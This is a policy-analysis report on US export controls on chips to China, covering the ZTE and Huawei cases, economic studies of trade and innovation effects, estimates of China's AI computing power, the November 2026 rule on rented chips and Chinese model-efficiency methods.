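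Huawei did not have to settle in 2019 because it had a stockpile of chips. The stockpile cannot explain why it held out in 2021, when its phone business had collapsed. By then it had other sources of income, including network equipment, and had not been offered a settlement.

Huawei's skill in chip design helped mainly when another company could manufacture the chips. HiSilicon, its design subsidiary, could replace many American chips in 2019 because TSMC was still making its designs. When TSMC stopped, Huawei's revenue fell by more than a quarter, even though HiSilicon's engineers were as capable as before. ZTE also designed some of its own chips. Huawei's design skill became valuable again once SMIC could manufacture a usable processor, and its AI chips now depend in a similar way on Chinese memory makers.

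State support is the hardest factor to assess. State-owned companies hold a large part of ZTE's controlling shareholder, whereas Huawei says that its employees own it, so formal ownership does not predict which company resisted. Beijing helped both companies. Xi appealed to Trump on ZTE's behalf, while help for Huawei seems to have come more through money and customers. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that an American industry association estimated state funding for Huawei's chip production at about $30 billion. CSIS describes a government group that directs research funds to private companies working on "bottleneck technologies". Without public accounts for the factories that supply Huawei, nobody can say how long it could have paid for them without state help.

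ZTE faced a huge immediate loss, had no substitute, and could end the ban on terms it could meet. Huawei's initial loss was smaller, it could develop substitutes more easily, and a concession was unlikely to restore its supply. Under the concession model, all these differences made ZTE more likely than Huawei to concede, so the two cases are consistent with the model but are a weak test of it. A company with Huawei's resources that was offered terms like ZTE's would be a better test.

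The cases show that an American cut-off can make a large Chinese company replace its leaders and accept outside monitors, and that a company can survive a long cut-off without making such concessions. But the cases are not independent, because the ban that worked on ZTE may have made the next one less likely to work. Huawei and the Chinese government had both seen ZTE shut down in 24 days, and Huawei was already stockpiling when its own cut-off began.

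## What trade and company data show about the chip controls

Huawei is one of about 1,100 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, and controls on whole types of chips and machines affect many others. Economists have used customs records, company accounts and patent filings to estimate what the controls changed. They find that American suppliers lost Chinese customers while European and Japanese toolmakers sold far more to China. They have reached conflicting results on how the controls affected Chinese research.

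### Trade in chips and chipmaking equipment

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studies controls on types of product rather than on listed companies. It uses monthly export data from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, covering 32 customs codes for chips, chipmaking equipment and wafers. It estimates how exports to China changed after four rounds of American controls, in June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023.

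The team compared exports across products, destinations and periods together, because the pandemic chip shortage and China's factory building also changed trade and would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. Suppose exports of a controlled machine grow by 80 per cent to China and by 20 per cent to other countries. Exports to China have then grown by 50 per cent relative to those to other countries (1.8/1.2 = 1.5). But if exports of uncontrolled products to China have also grown by 25 per cent relative to those to other countries, some of that growth reflects general Chinese demand. Dividing 1.5 by 1.25 gives 1.2, so the estimated effect of the controls is a 20 per cent increase.

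Because the controls arrived in stages, the team also ran a "staggered" version. It compares newly controlled products only with products that were not yet controlled or never would be, since exports of products already under control might still be adjusting. Before the controls, exports of both groups to China followed similar trends, which supports the method. The estimate would still be wrong if China, for its own reasons, had begun buying more of exactly the controlled products at the same time.

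| Exporter | Change in equipment exports to China | Change in chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No clear change | −21.6% |
| European Union | +139% | No clear change |
| Japan | +65% | −16% |
| Singapore | +94% | +37% |
| South Korea | No clear change | No clear change |
| Malaysia | No clear change | No clear change |
| Taiwan | −38% | −26% |
| All except the United States | +66% | No clear change |

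The 66 per cent rise in equipment exports was worth about $11.5 billion a year. Chip exports from the six other suppliers rose in the first months after a control but were about 36 per cent lower by the tenth month, a fall that the average for chips does not show.

The fall in American chip exports is only weakly statistically significant, and an export tax of about 4 per cent would have had a similar effect. This seems small for a policy meant to stop sales, but the customs codes are broad, so sales of the restricted chips may have fallen much further. The code for processors covers both AI chips and cheap controllers for household appliances, and most of these products never needed a licence. The 32 codes do not include servers, so the data omit AI chips that reached China inside them.

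Taiwan was the only exporter whose sales of both chips and equipment clearly fell. Bonnet and colleagues attribute this to its close ties with the American chip industry and the reach of the foreign direct product rule. The fall probably also reflects TSMC's production of Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, since some of the loss appears in Taiwan's trade figures when the US government blocks an Nvidia sale. European and Japanese equipment makers were less exposed to American pressure, and their governments introduced major equipment controls only in 2023.

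### How much of the increase was stockpiling

The timing suggests that Chinese chipmakers were buying ahead of further restrictions. Equipment exports from the other suppliers rose 28 per cent after the October 2022 controls and 74 per cent after those of November 2023, and the effect became large only about eight months after a control began. By then Chinese buyers knew that the Dutch and Japanese governments were tightening their rules too. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that in July 2024 the heads of two Dutch toolmakers, ASML and ASM, expected Chinese orders to fall because customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought. Many of the machines were probably not yet installed.

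China was also building many factories for older types of chip, so stockpiling was not the only cause. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in China's demand for each wider group of related products, a stricter test, the estimated increase fell from 66 to 37 per cent. This suggests that a general boom in demand explains a large part of the increase, though companies that feared new controls may have stockpiled the related products too. If stockpiling was the main cause, Chinese purchases should later have fallen below their earlier trend, but the data end too soon to show whether they did.

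A stock of chipmaking machines is also more useful than a stock of chips or memory. Huawei uses up its stored memory as it builds processors, whereas a lithography machine can print chips for many years if its owner can get parts and repairs.

Some of the equipment in the "third country" figures came from American companies. CSIS compared the Chinese sales of the three largest American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, with all American exports of such equipment to China. The companies' sales were 1.6 times the exports in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024, so at most a third of their 2024 Chinese sales can have been shipped from the United States. KLA's chief executive told investors in 2020 that he understood new rules to affect machines made in California, and the company also had plants in Singapore and Israel. Singapore's 94 per cent increase probably includes American machines,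 so it overstates how far China replaced American suppliers.

### Suppliers that lost Chinese customers

In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied controls on named companies. They used a database of supplier relationships to find the American suppliers of Chinese organisations on three American control lists, and compared those suppliers with similar exporters to China that had no listed customers.

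The suppliers dropped their listed customers, as intended. But they also ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with other Chinese customers and formed 60 to 68 per cent fewer new ones. They may have expected further controls, or feared that a buyer would pass goods on to a listed company. A listing can therefore also reduce supply to companies that are not on the list. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones at home or in allied countries.

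Affected suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent within 20 days of a listing, after allowing for wider market movements. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion. The total reflects what investors expected the companies to lose, not money already lost. Company accounts show that revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and employment by 6.6 per cent compared with similar firms, while investment did not clearly change.

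CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead*, a reply to one of the study's co-authors, accepts that controls reduce American profits but argues that it matters more whether American companies lose ground to foreign competitors. A sale that nobody makes therefore matters less than one that a competitor takes. By this standard, the early controls did poorly. Crosignani and colleagues find that listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and that their existing suppliers in other countries earned more revenue.

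American toolmakers did better than the average supplier. CSIS found that the revenue of the three largest grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, although stockpiling probably inflated the later figures. The US Census Bureau's *CTRL+EXP+DEL* shows that the share of American exports under controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so the costs of controls now matter to more exporters.

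Japanese exporters could adjust more easily. *Supply Chain Decoupling* (Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura, 2024) finds no clear break with China in broad trade data, but it does find effects on narrow categories of goods, including a fall in Japanese exports of high-end semiconductors to China after the US added Huawei to the Entity List. *The Collateral Damage of US Export Control Regulations on Japanese Suppliers’ Exports* (Hayakawa and Ito) tracks Huawei's main Japanese suppliers from 2016 to 2021. These companies exported less to China in 2020, and sold more in Japan and then in the rest of Asia. Their overall performance suffered little, according to a summary by the Japanese research institute RIETI (2025).

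*The impact of US export controls on firms' export behavior* (Jinji, Ito and Matsuura, 2025) uses customs data that identify individual buyers. It finds that Japanese companies sold much less to Chinese firms on the Entity List and more to Chinese firms that were not on it. American suppliers had avoided both groups, perhaps because they feared American penalties more than Japanese suppliers did. The additional Japanese sales may have gone to new users, or some of the new buyers may have been intermediaries for the listed firms.

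### Research and patents in Chinese companies

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that a listing reduces the average Chinese company's revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent. It finds no significant effect on measures of solvency and concludes that listed companies shrink but generally survive.

The data probably overstate how likely listed firms are to survive. Only 149 of the 1,227 firms had enough data to be included, and each needed at least three years of accounts after its listing, so the sample excludes any company that closed sooner. The revenue figure may also be too high, because a listed company can move business to a new affiliate and the data do not track such moves.

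Several teams have studied whether export controls make Chinese companies more inventive. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has an unusually good comparison group. In 2006 Washington proposed controls on 77 types of product that could help China's military, but it dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect in 2007. The paper compares Chinese importers of the 59 controlled products with importers of the 18 dropped ones, using data up to 2013.

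Imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 90 per cent, and total imports of them fell by 55 per cent, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. The affected companies then spent 49 per cent more on research and development (R&D) and applied for 41 per cent more patents. Much of the extra patenting was unrelated to the controlled products. In one alternative test that matched similar companies more closely, the rise in patents remained, but the rise in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant.

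Chinese suppliers of the controlled products filed 361 per cent more related patents, but from a base of only about 0.02 a year each. The increase of 0.07 amounts to one extra application a year for every 14 suppliers. The list of suppliers comes from tax records for 2014, seven years after the rule. Companies that had learned to make the controlled products by then were more likely to be on it, which may exaggerate the effect.

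*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank working paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), reports the opposite result for companies on the Entity List. It compares 182 listed companies with similar unlisted ones and finds that listing reduced both the number and quality of patents. All of the decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, and companies that already held many patents were less affected.

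The two results can both be true if losing access to a component affects a company differently from losing collaborators. A company that can't import a component has a reason to develop one, and it still has its researchers and partners. A company on the Entity List may also lose American colleagues who were helping it invent.

Other studies of the Entity List are also divided. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) finds that listing stimulates innovation, with a significant effect among companies that rely heavily on American imports or sell only in China. It also finds that American suppliers innovate less. *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* (Yu, Wang and Zhang) uses data from 2010 to 2017 and finds that controls harmed innovation at first but later pushed companies to spend more on R&D.

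*U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* reports that R&D intensity rose by about 17 per cent in the year after a listing, with little or no improvement in results. R&D intensity usually means R&D spending divided by revenue, so it can rise because revenue falls. For example, if a company spends 10 on R&D out of revenue of 100, then loses a fifth of its revenue while its R&D intensity rises by 17 per cent, its R&D spending falls to about 9.4.

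Patents are also an imperfect measure, because companies apply for them where they expect to sell. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that American applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields compared with other fields. They fell because American companies had less to protect in China, not because their engineers had become less inventive. Across the studies, the evidence that controls can make Chinese companies try harder is stronger than the evidence that controls make them succeed.

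### Chinese-made chipmaking equipment

China has made clearer progress in building its own chipmaking machines. CSIS put Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic market at 9.6 per cent in 2023, or 15 per cent by another estimate. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that this share rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, above an official target of 30 per cent. Chinese companies now supply 40 per cent of the machines for etching silicon and depositing thin films on it.

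Stockpiling could explain part of the increase. If China buys 75 units of foreign equipment and 25 of Chinese equipment in one year, the Chinese share is 25 per cent. If it then cuts foreign purchases by a third because it has enough in stock, the Chinese share rises to 33 per cent without any growth in Chinese sales. Differences in how the estimates define the market may also explain part of the jump between 2023 and 2024.

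China wanted its own chipmaking equipment industry long before the controls. A 2015 government roadmap set targets for each type of machine, including Chinese extreme ultraviolet lithography by 2030. Chinese toolmakers' R&D spending grew very quickly after 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar-cell equipment manufacturing without any American controls to prompt it. CSIS concludes that the complexity of a technology predicts China's progress better than the strictness of the controls on it.

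The controls changed the behaviour of customers, who had been reluctant to buy Chinese machines while better foreign ones were available. The memory maker YMTC began replacing American equipment in 2019, a year after the ZTE ban, although no significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time. More than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on the replacement. As more companies did the same, Chinese toolmakers gained the orders and factory experience that subsidies alone had not given them.

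So the controls probably sped up the use of Chinese chipmaking equipment without creating the policy behind it. Most of the gains seem to be in equipment for older chips. A team in Shenzhen has reportedly built an extreme ultraviolet machine with parts from older ASML models, but supplying a whole industry is much harder than building one machine.

### When a shortage leads to a substitute

Japan's restrictions on exports to South Korea show how much the result can vary among products, even within one dispute. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export three chemicals that South Korean companies needed to make chips and displays. Japan cited security concerns, but South Korea saw the move as retaliation for court rulings ordering Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

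*The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (Makioka and Zhang, 2023) finds a large fall in Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for etching and cleaning, but not of the other two chemicals. Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42 per cent in 2018 to about 13 per cent in 2021, and South Korean companies began producing purer grades themselves. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, was harder to replace, and Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell only from about 93 to 79 per cent. Some of the new supply reportedly came from a Japanese company's joint venture in Belgium.

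South Korea did not give way while the pressure was greatest. It complained to the World Trade Organization, threatened to end an intelligence-sharing agreement with Japan and paid for research into substitutes. In March 2023 a new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, announced that a South Korean foundation would compensate the victims, and Japan lifted the restrictions that month. By then the missing chemicals had become a minor problem, and Yoon had other reasons to settle, including that he wanted closer security ties with Japan. The settlement therefore may not contradict the concession model, even though it looks like a concession that came only after a substitute had arrived.

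The history of cotton gives a better idea of when shortages lead to invention. During the American Civil War, Britain lost most of its American cotton and turned to India, whose cotton was dirtier and harder to process. The economist Walker Hanlon found that British inventors responded with a burst of patents for machines to clean and prepare it. They had a plentiful but inferior substitute and could see which problems they needed to solve.

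Réka Juhász studied France during the Napoleonic Wars, when a blockade kept out British goods. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, she found that the blockade encouraged French firms to adopt mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting effects on industry. The technology already existed in Britain, but French firms needed a market in which they could learn to use it without British competition.

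Chinese makers of etching and deposition machines are in a similar position. They have foreign machines to study, customers who want an alternative and a large market for older chips. Advanced lithography is less similar, because no slightly worse machine is freely available to improve on. Chipmaking technology also changes faster than the leading technology did in the cotton cases, so a Chinese toolmaker may take five years to match a foreign machine and find that foreign chipmakers have moved on to a better one.

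### Secret trade, motives and military use

Customs records list what exporters declare, so they are poor evidence on smuggling. Bonnet and colleagues looked for signs that goods were reaching China through South-East Asia. American exports of controlled products to the region did not clearly change, but the other suppliers' equipment exports there rose about half as much as their exports to China. Some of these machines may have gone on to China, and others must have gone to the region's own chip factories. The team did not trace the machines further.

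Motives are also hard to infer from the data. A Chinese company that buys twice as many machines may be stockpiling, expanding as planned, or preparing to copy them, and the customs entry would be the same in each case. YMTC changed its purchasing because of what had happened to ZTE, so a researcher who dated the effect from the first controls on YMTC itself would have missed the start of the change.

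Military use is harder still to observe. The 2007 rule was meant to keep certain products from strengthening China's armed forces. Liu and colleagues show that Chinese manufacturers imported fewer of these products and filed more patents, but they cannot tell from their data whether a weapons maker got the same parts through an intermediary. To find that out, investigators need to open the weapons and identify the parts inside.

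## How Chinese AI developers replaced the missing chips

Customs records miss much of the computing power that Chinese AI developers use. Smugglers bring some chips into the country, and others stay in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent them. Analysts who have tried to count these chips, along with the ones China buys legally or makes itself, find that most of the total computing power still comes from American-designed chips. Chinese developers have also learned to build models that need less computing power, and some have trained their models on answers from American models.

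### Four sources of computing power

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
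| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. Nearly half of it comes from about 1.5 million H20s, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. The H20 computes slowly but moves data quickly, so it is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models, and counting it in H100-equivalents understates its value. The figure for Chinese chips may be too high, because it assumes the chips perform as their makers specify. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of that figure, and many Huawei chips contain foreign parts.

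The amount of rented computing power is the least certain. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would say. If nearly all the rented chips are American-designed, such chips still provided about two-thirds of China's computing power more than three years after the controls began.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* reached the same total by working from demand. It estimated that Chinese chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance and model training need at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, and assumed that 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million. Assuming 30 per cent would give 1.9 million, and 10 per cent would give 5.6 million. The 20 per cent figure came from conversations and commonly cited ranges, so the match between the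 two articles adds little confidence in the total.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher figure for smuggling, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025 and a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Their central assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but they consider anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible, and this uncertainty accounts for much of the range. This method gave a median of 530,000. A separate calculation, based on the number of sellers in China and the volumes they handle, gave a median of 700,000.

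Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates are closer in number of chips than in computing power. According to Epoch AI's comparison, ChinaTalk's estimate amounts to about 378,000 smuggled chips and Epoch AI's to 466,000. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, while ChinaTalk assumes a smaller share. The estimates are not independent, because both draw on CNAS (2025), which estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024.

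Epoch AI describes its figure of 660,000 for smuggled chips as roughly a third of China's computing power, whereas smuggled chips make up only 16 per cent of ChinaTalk's total. Much of the difference arises because ChinaTalk counts rented chips and Epoch AI does not. If we put Epoch AI's figure into ChinaTalk's table, smuggled chips make up 33 per cent of the computing power inside China, but 22 per cent once rented chips are included. Rented chips also help to explain why estimates of China's share of the world's computing power vary. ChinaTalk's figures give 14 per cent with rented chips and 9 per cent without them, and the lower figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of a tenth.

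The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls, published larger numbers in October 2026. According to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, on the Russian technology site ServerNews, the institute estimated China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expected 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 per cent of it from American-designed chips. It attributed 24 per cent of the 2026 supply to rental and 22 per cent to smuggling, or about a million H100-equivalents each, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint.

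The later date probably explains most of the increase since April. Chinese companies kept buying and renting chips throughout 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which summarises the institute's findings, they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI. These cards are normally used for games and design, and they fall just below the export limits.

| Estimate | Period | Includes rented chips | Total (H100-equivalents) | Smuggled |
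|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Mostly to end of 2025 | Yes | 2.8 million | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | To end of 2025 | No | About 1.9 million, implied | 660,000 |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | 2026 | Yes | 4.6 million | About 1 million |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | To November 2026 | Yes | About 6 million, implied | Not given |

In November ChinaTalk lowered its estimate of the rented share from more than a third to about a fifth. Its new model puts rented clusters at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than in April, so the other sources must have grown faster or been underestimated before. If 1.2 million is a fifth, the total is about 6 million, well above the Institute for Progress's figure. The two estimates differ by a third, though both were careful and made only a month apart.

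Rented chips matter more for training than their share suggests, because they sit in larger clusters than most chips in China. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the computing power available to Chinese firms for training the most advanced models. The chips in a training run mainly exchange data with each other, so a distant developer only has to get its data to the site and the finished model back. ChinaTalk's April article had doubted that Chinese developers could do large training runs so far from home. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

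### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on rented computing power on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to CBS News, the Commerce Department wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls. Megaspeed, a cloud company, was under investigation for possible smuggling.

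Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A customer counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, and the same test applies to Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo.

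The rule also covers some obvious ways to avoid the threshold. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that an operator must add up the capacity of separate sites that work as a single pool. The bureau will presume a supplier knows about Chinese customers if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information about who its customers are.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules. The bureau will review applications case by case and has not published any criteria. Suppliers also need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale.

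The main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos to show a user. It applies only to computing power used for nothing else, and the operator must file a report. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, both recommends videos and trains large AI models. ChinaTalk believes ByteDance is the customer that provides 69 per cent of DayOne's revenue. DayOne runs the two largest sites in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data-centre industry. A large part of China's rented supply could therefore depend on how strictly the bureau checks this exemption. The restrictions also do not cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects the bureau to clarify this.

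The bureau's legal position is open to dispute. WilmerHale points out that the bureau previously supported a bill to control remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. In guidance issued in May, the bureau reminded exporters that chips for Chinese-owned companies abroad needed licences, but it did not tell lawful data centres to stop operating (BIS, 2026). It now says that a licence was always required if a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about earlier deployments "contestable".

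The rule threatens future growth more than current supply. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that, before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies' rented computing power to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If the rule stopped all of this rental and nothing replaced it, the institute's 2027 forecast for China's total computing power would fall by about a third, from 8.8 million to 6 million, which is still more than China had in 2026.

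The rule will probably stop only part of the renting. In ChinaTalk's model, each additional tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule stops puts the growth of China's most useful computing power a little over a month further behind by the end of 2028. At that rate, the rule would have to stop more than half of the renting to cause a six-month delay. ChinaTalk expects a shorter delay in the quality of China's AI models.

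### The first weeks under the rule

The evidence on how companies have responded is only weeks old and consists mostly of warnings and postponed deals. Nobody can yet say how much computing power Chinese companies will lose.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of Tencent's next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News. A day later Eddie Wu, chief executive of the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Executives have reasons to lower investors' expectations, but Lau and Wu had little to gain from admitting how much their companies depended on foreign chips.

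Suppliers and lenders became cautious at once. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, The Straits Times reports, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in South-East Asia. Damac, a Dubai data-centre company, provides infrastructure for Alibaba, according to Mint. The day after the rule took effect, its Malaysian arm gave up a deposit to cancel a $49 million land purchase. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants American companies to make up at least 70 per cent of its customers by mid-2027. Some data-centre operators already had contracts that let them end service to Chinese customers if American rules changed.

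American suppliers reacted similarly when they dropped unlisted Chinese customers along with listed ones. A company that might lose access to Nvidia has good reason to stop before anyone orders it to. But people in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that some small operators with only Chinese customers might find it more profitable to smuggle their chips into China.

Chinese chips can't fill the gap quickly because Huawei's output is limited. The Straits Times reports that SMIC is running at 98 per cent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips. Large companies with their own data centres can manage better than start-ups, which may have to rent computing power from their competitors. Beijing has added to the shortage by holding back Nvidia chips that Washington had agreed to license.

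DeepSeek has been training its next main model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. These projects must have been planned before November, so they are responses to earlier controls and to pressure from Beijing.

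The shortage of computing power also began before the rule. Moonshot AI, the start-up behind the Kimi models, stopped taking new subscribers in July, shortly after releasing Kimi K3, and apologised for limiting use in October. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot can read, to free chips for training.

### Models that need less arithmetic

Chinese developers have also reduced the number of chips they need. In testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, Chan (2026) described several of their methods. The most important is probably the "mixture-of-experts" design, which runs only a small part of the model at a time.

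A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates each new token using its parameters, which are numbers set during training. In an ordinary "dense" model, processing each token uses nearly every parameter, and each parameter requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. So a dense model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token.

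Now suppose that the designers keep 10 billion parameters in use for every token and divide the other 90 billion into 90 "experts" of 1 billion each. For each token, a small part of the model called a router picks the six experts that seem most useful. The model then processes the token with 10 + 6 = 16 billion parameters, which takes 32 billion operations, 84 per cent fewer than in the dense model. Real models choose experts separately at each of many layers, but this reduces computation in the same way. It also reduces the computation needed for training, where the model processes trillions of tokens.

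The design reduces arithmetic but not memory use. The next token may need six different experts, so the chips must hold all 100 billion parameters. At 8 bits each, these take up 100 gigabytes, more than the 80 on a standard H100. Chinese developers reduce the memory needed with quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely. At 4 bits the same model needs 50 gigabytes and fits on one chip, though very low precision can make its answers worse. Moonshot designed its Kimi K2 Thinking model to run at 4 bits. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also reduced the computing resources needed to handle long documents by changing how a model relates each token to earlier ones. These savings are especially useful on Huawei's chips, because memory is the main limit on their supply.

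American companies can use the same methods, and they are also moving to 4-bit chips and models. Chan argues that efficiency is more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity, and he names scarce capital as a cause alongside export controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. A company with so much less money would want efficient models even if it could buy any chip.

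Developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means putting many questions to a stronger model and training their own model on its answers. Companies often distil their own models legitimately, as CNAS (2026) explains, but American companies forbid competitors to distil theirs. According to Toner (2026), Anthropic found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be distillation. It later attributed more than 151 million messages in three months to Alibaba, 80,000 Hours reports. Anthropic competes with these firms, but OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. OpenAI suspended users affiliated with Alibaba in mid-2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. A supplier can withdraw access to a model at any time,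 as with rented chips, at least from users it can identify. Chan thinks distillation can't fully explain Chinese progress, since Chinese laboratories have published real innovations that American researchers recognise.

### Did the controls push China towards open models?

Most leading Chinese developers release "open-weight" models, whose parameters anyone can download. This helps a company that is short of chips, because people can run the model on their own hardware instead of the developer's. But the developer also earns less. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic combined earn from AI. The Chinese firms therefore have less money for chips.

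Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a link between American policy and the use of open AI software. They counted "forks", the copies that users make of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, in the weeks around four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

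After these events, weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project among users associated with China, and by 0.012 among users associated with the United States. The difference is about one extra copy a week for every eight projects. The team made the same comparison for projects unrelated to language models, which helps to rule out a general rise in Chinese activity on GitHub as the explanation.

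However, the study had no data on where users were. It inferred their location from the time of day, assigning forks made in the 18 hours after midnight to China and the rest to the United States. GitHub's records use universal time, and if the study does too, its "Chinese" users include people working normal hours in Europe and India, and Americans working in the morning on the East Coast. The result may show only that developers outside the United States became more interested in language models.

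Other news could also have caused the increase. DeepSeek released its V3 model 24 days after the December 2024 controls, within the five weeks that the study examined. The CHIPS Act did not restrict sales of AI chips to China, so a response to it would not be evidence about the effects of a cut-off. However, Jin and colleagues report that the difference was largest around the export controls.

They also found that Chinese researchers wrote more papers on efficient AI after 2022, relative to Americans. This measure compares the number of papers, not their share of each country's AI research. If each country started with 100 such papers a quarter, and total AI research then doubled in China and grew by half in the United States, the gap would rise from zero to 50 even if efficiency's share of research stayed the same in both countries.

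Jin and colleagues say only that the pattern is consistent with a response to the controls. China had other reasons to support open models. Its five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 promoted open-source software before the October 2022 controls, and free models help lesser-known companies win users abroad. The controls may well have strengthened the case for openness, but the fork counts can't show how much.

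### How far behind Chinese models are, and what the controls changed

The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that China's best models perform about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. 80,000 Hours describes the estimate as covering dozens of tests. Mint reports a similar estimate, roughly six months, from researchers in both countries. In April, Chan put the gap at several months or more. These comparisons can't include unreleased models, and a model can do well on tests but less well at long practical tasks.

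The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power as China. ServerNews describes this as computing power for training, which would explain why the ratio is much larger than the two countries' shares of all AI chips suggest. The institute would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. It estimates that distillation closes roughly half of that gap and is as useful to Chinese companies as having four times as many chips.

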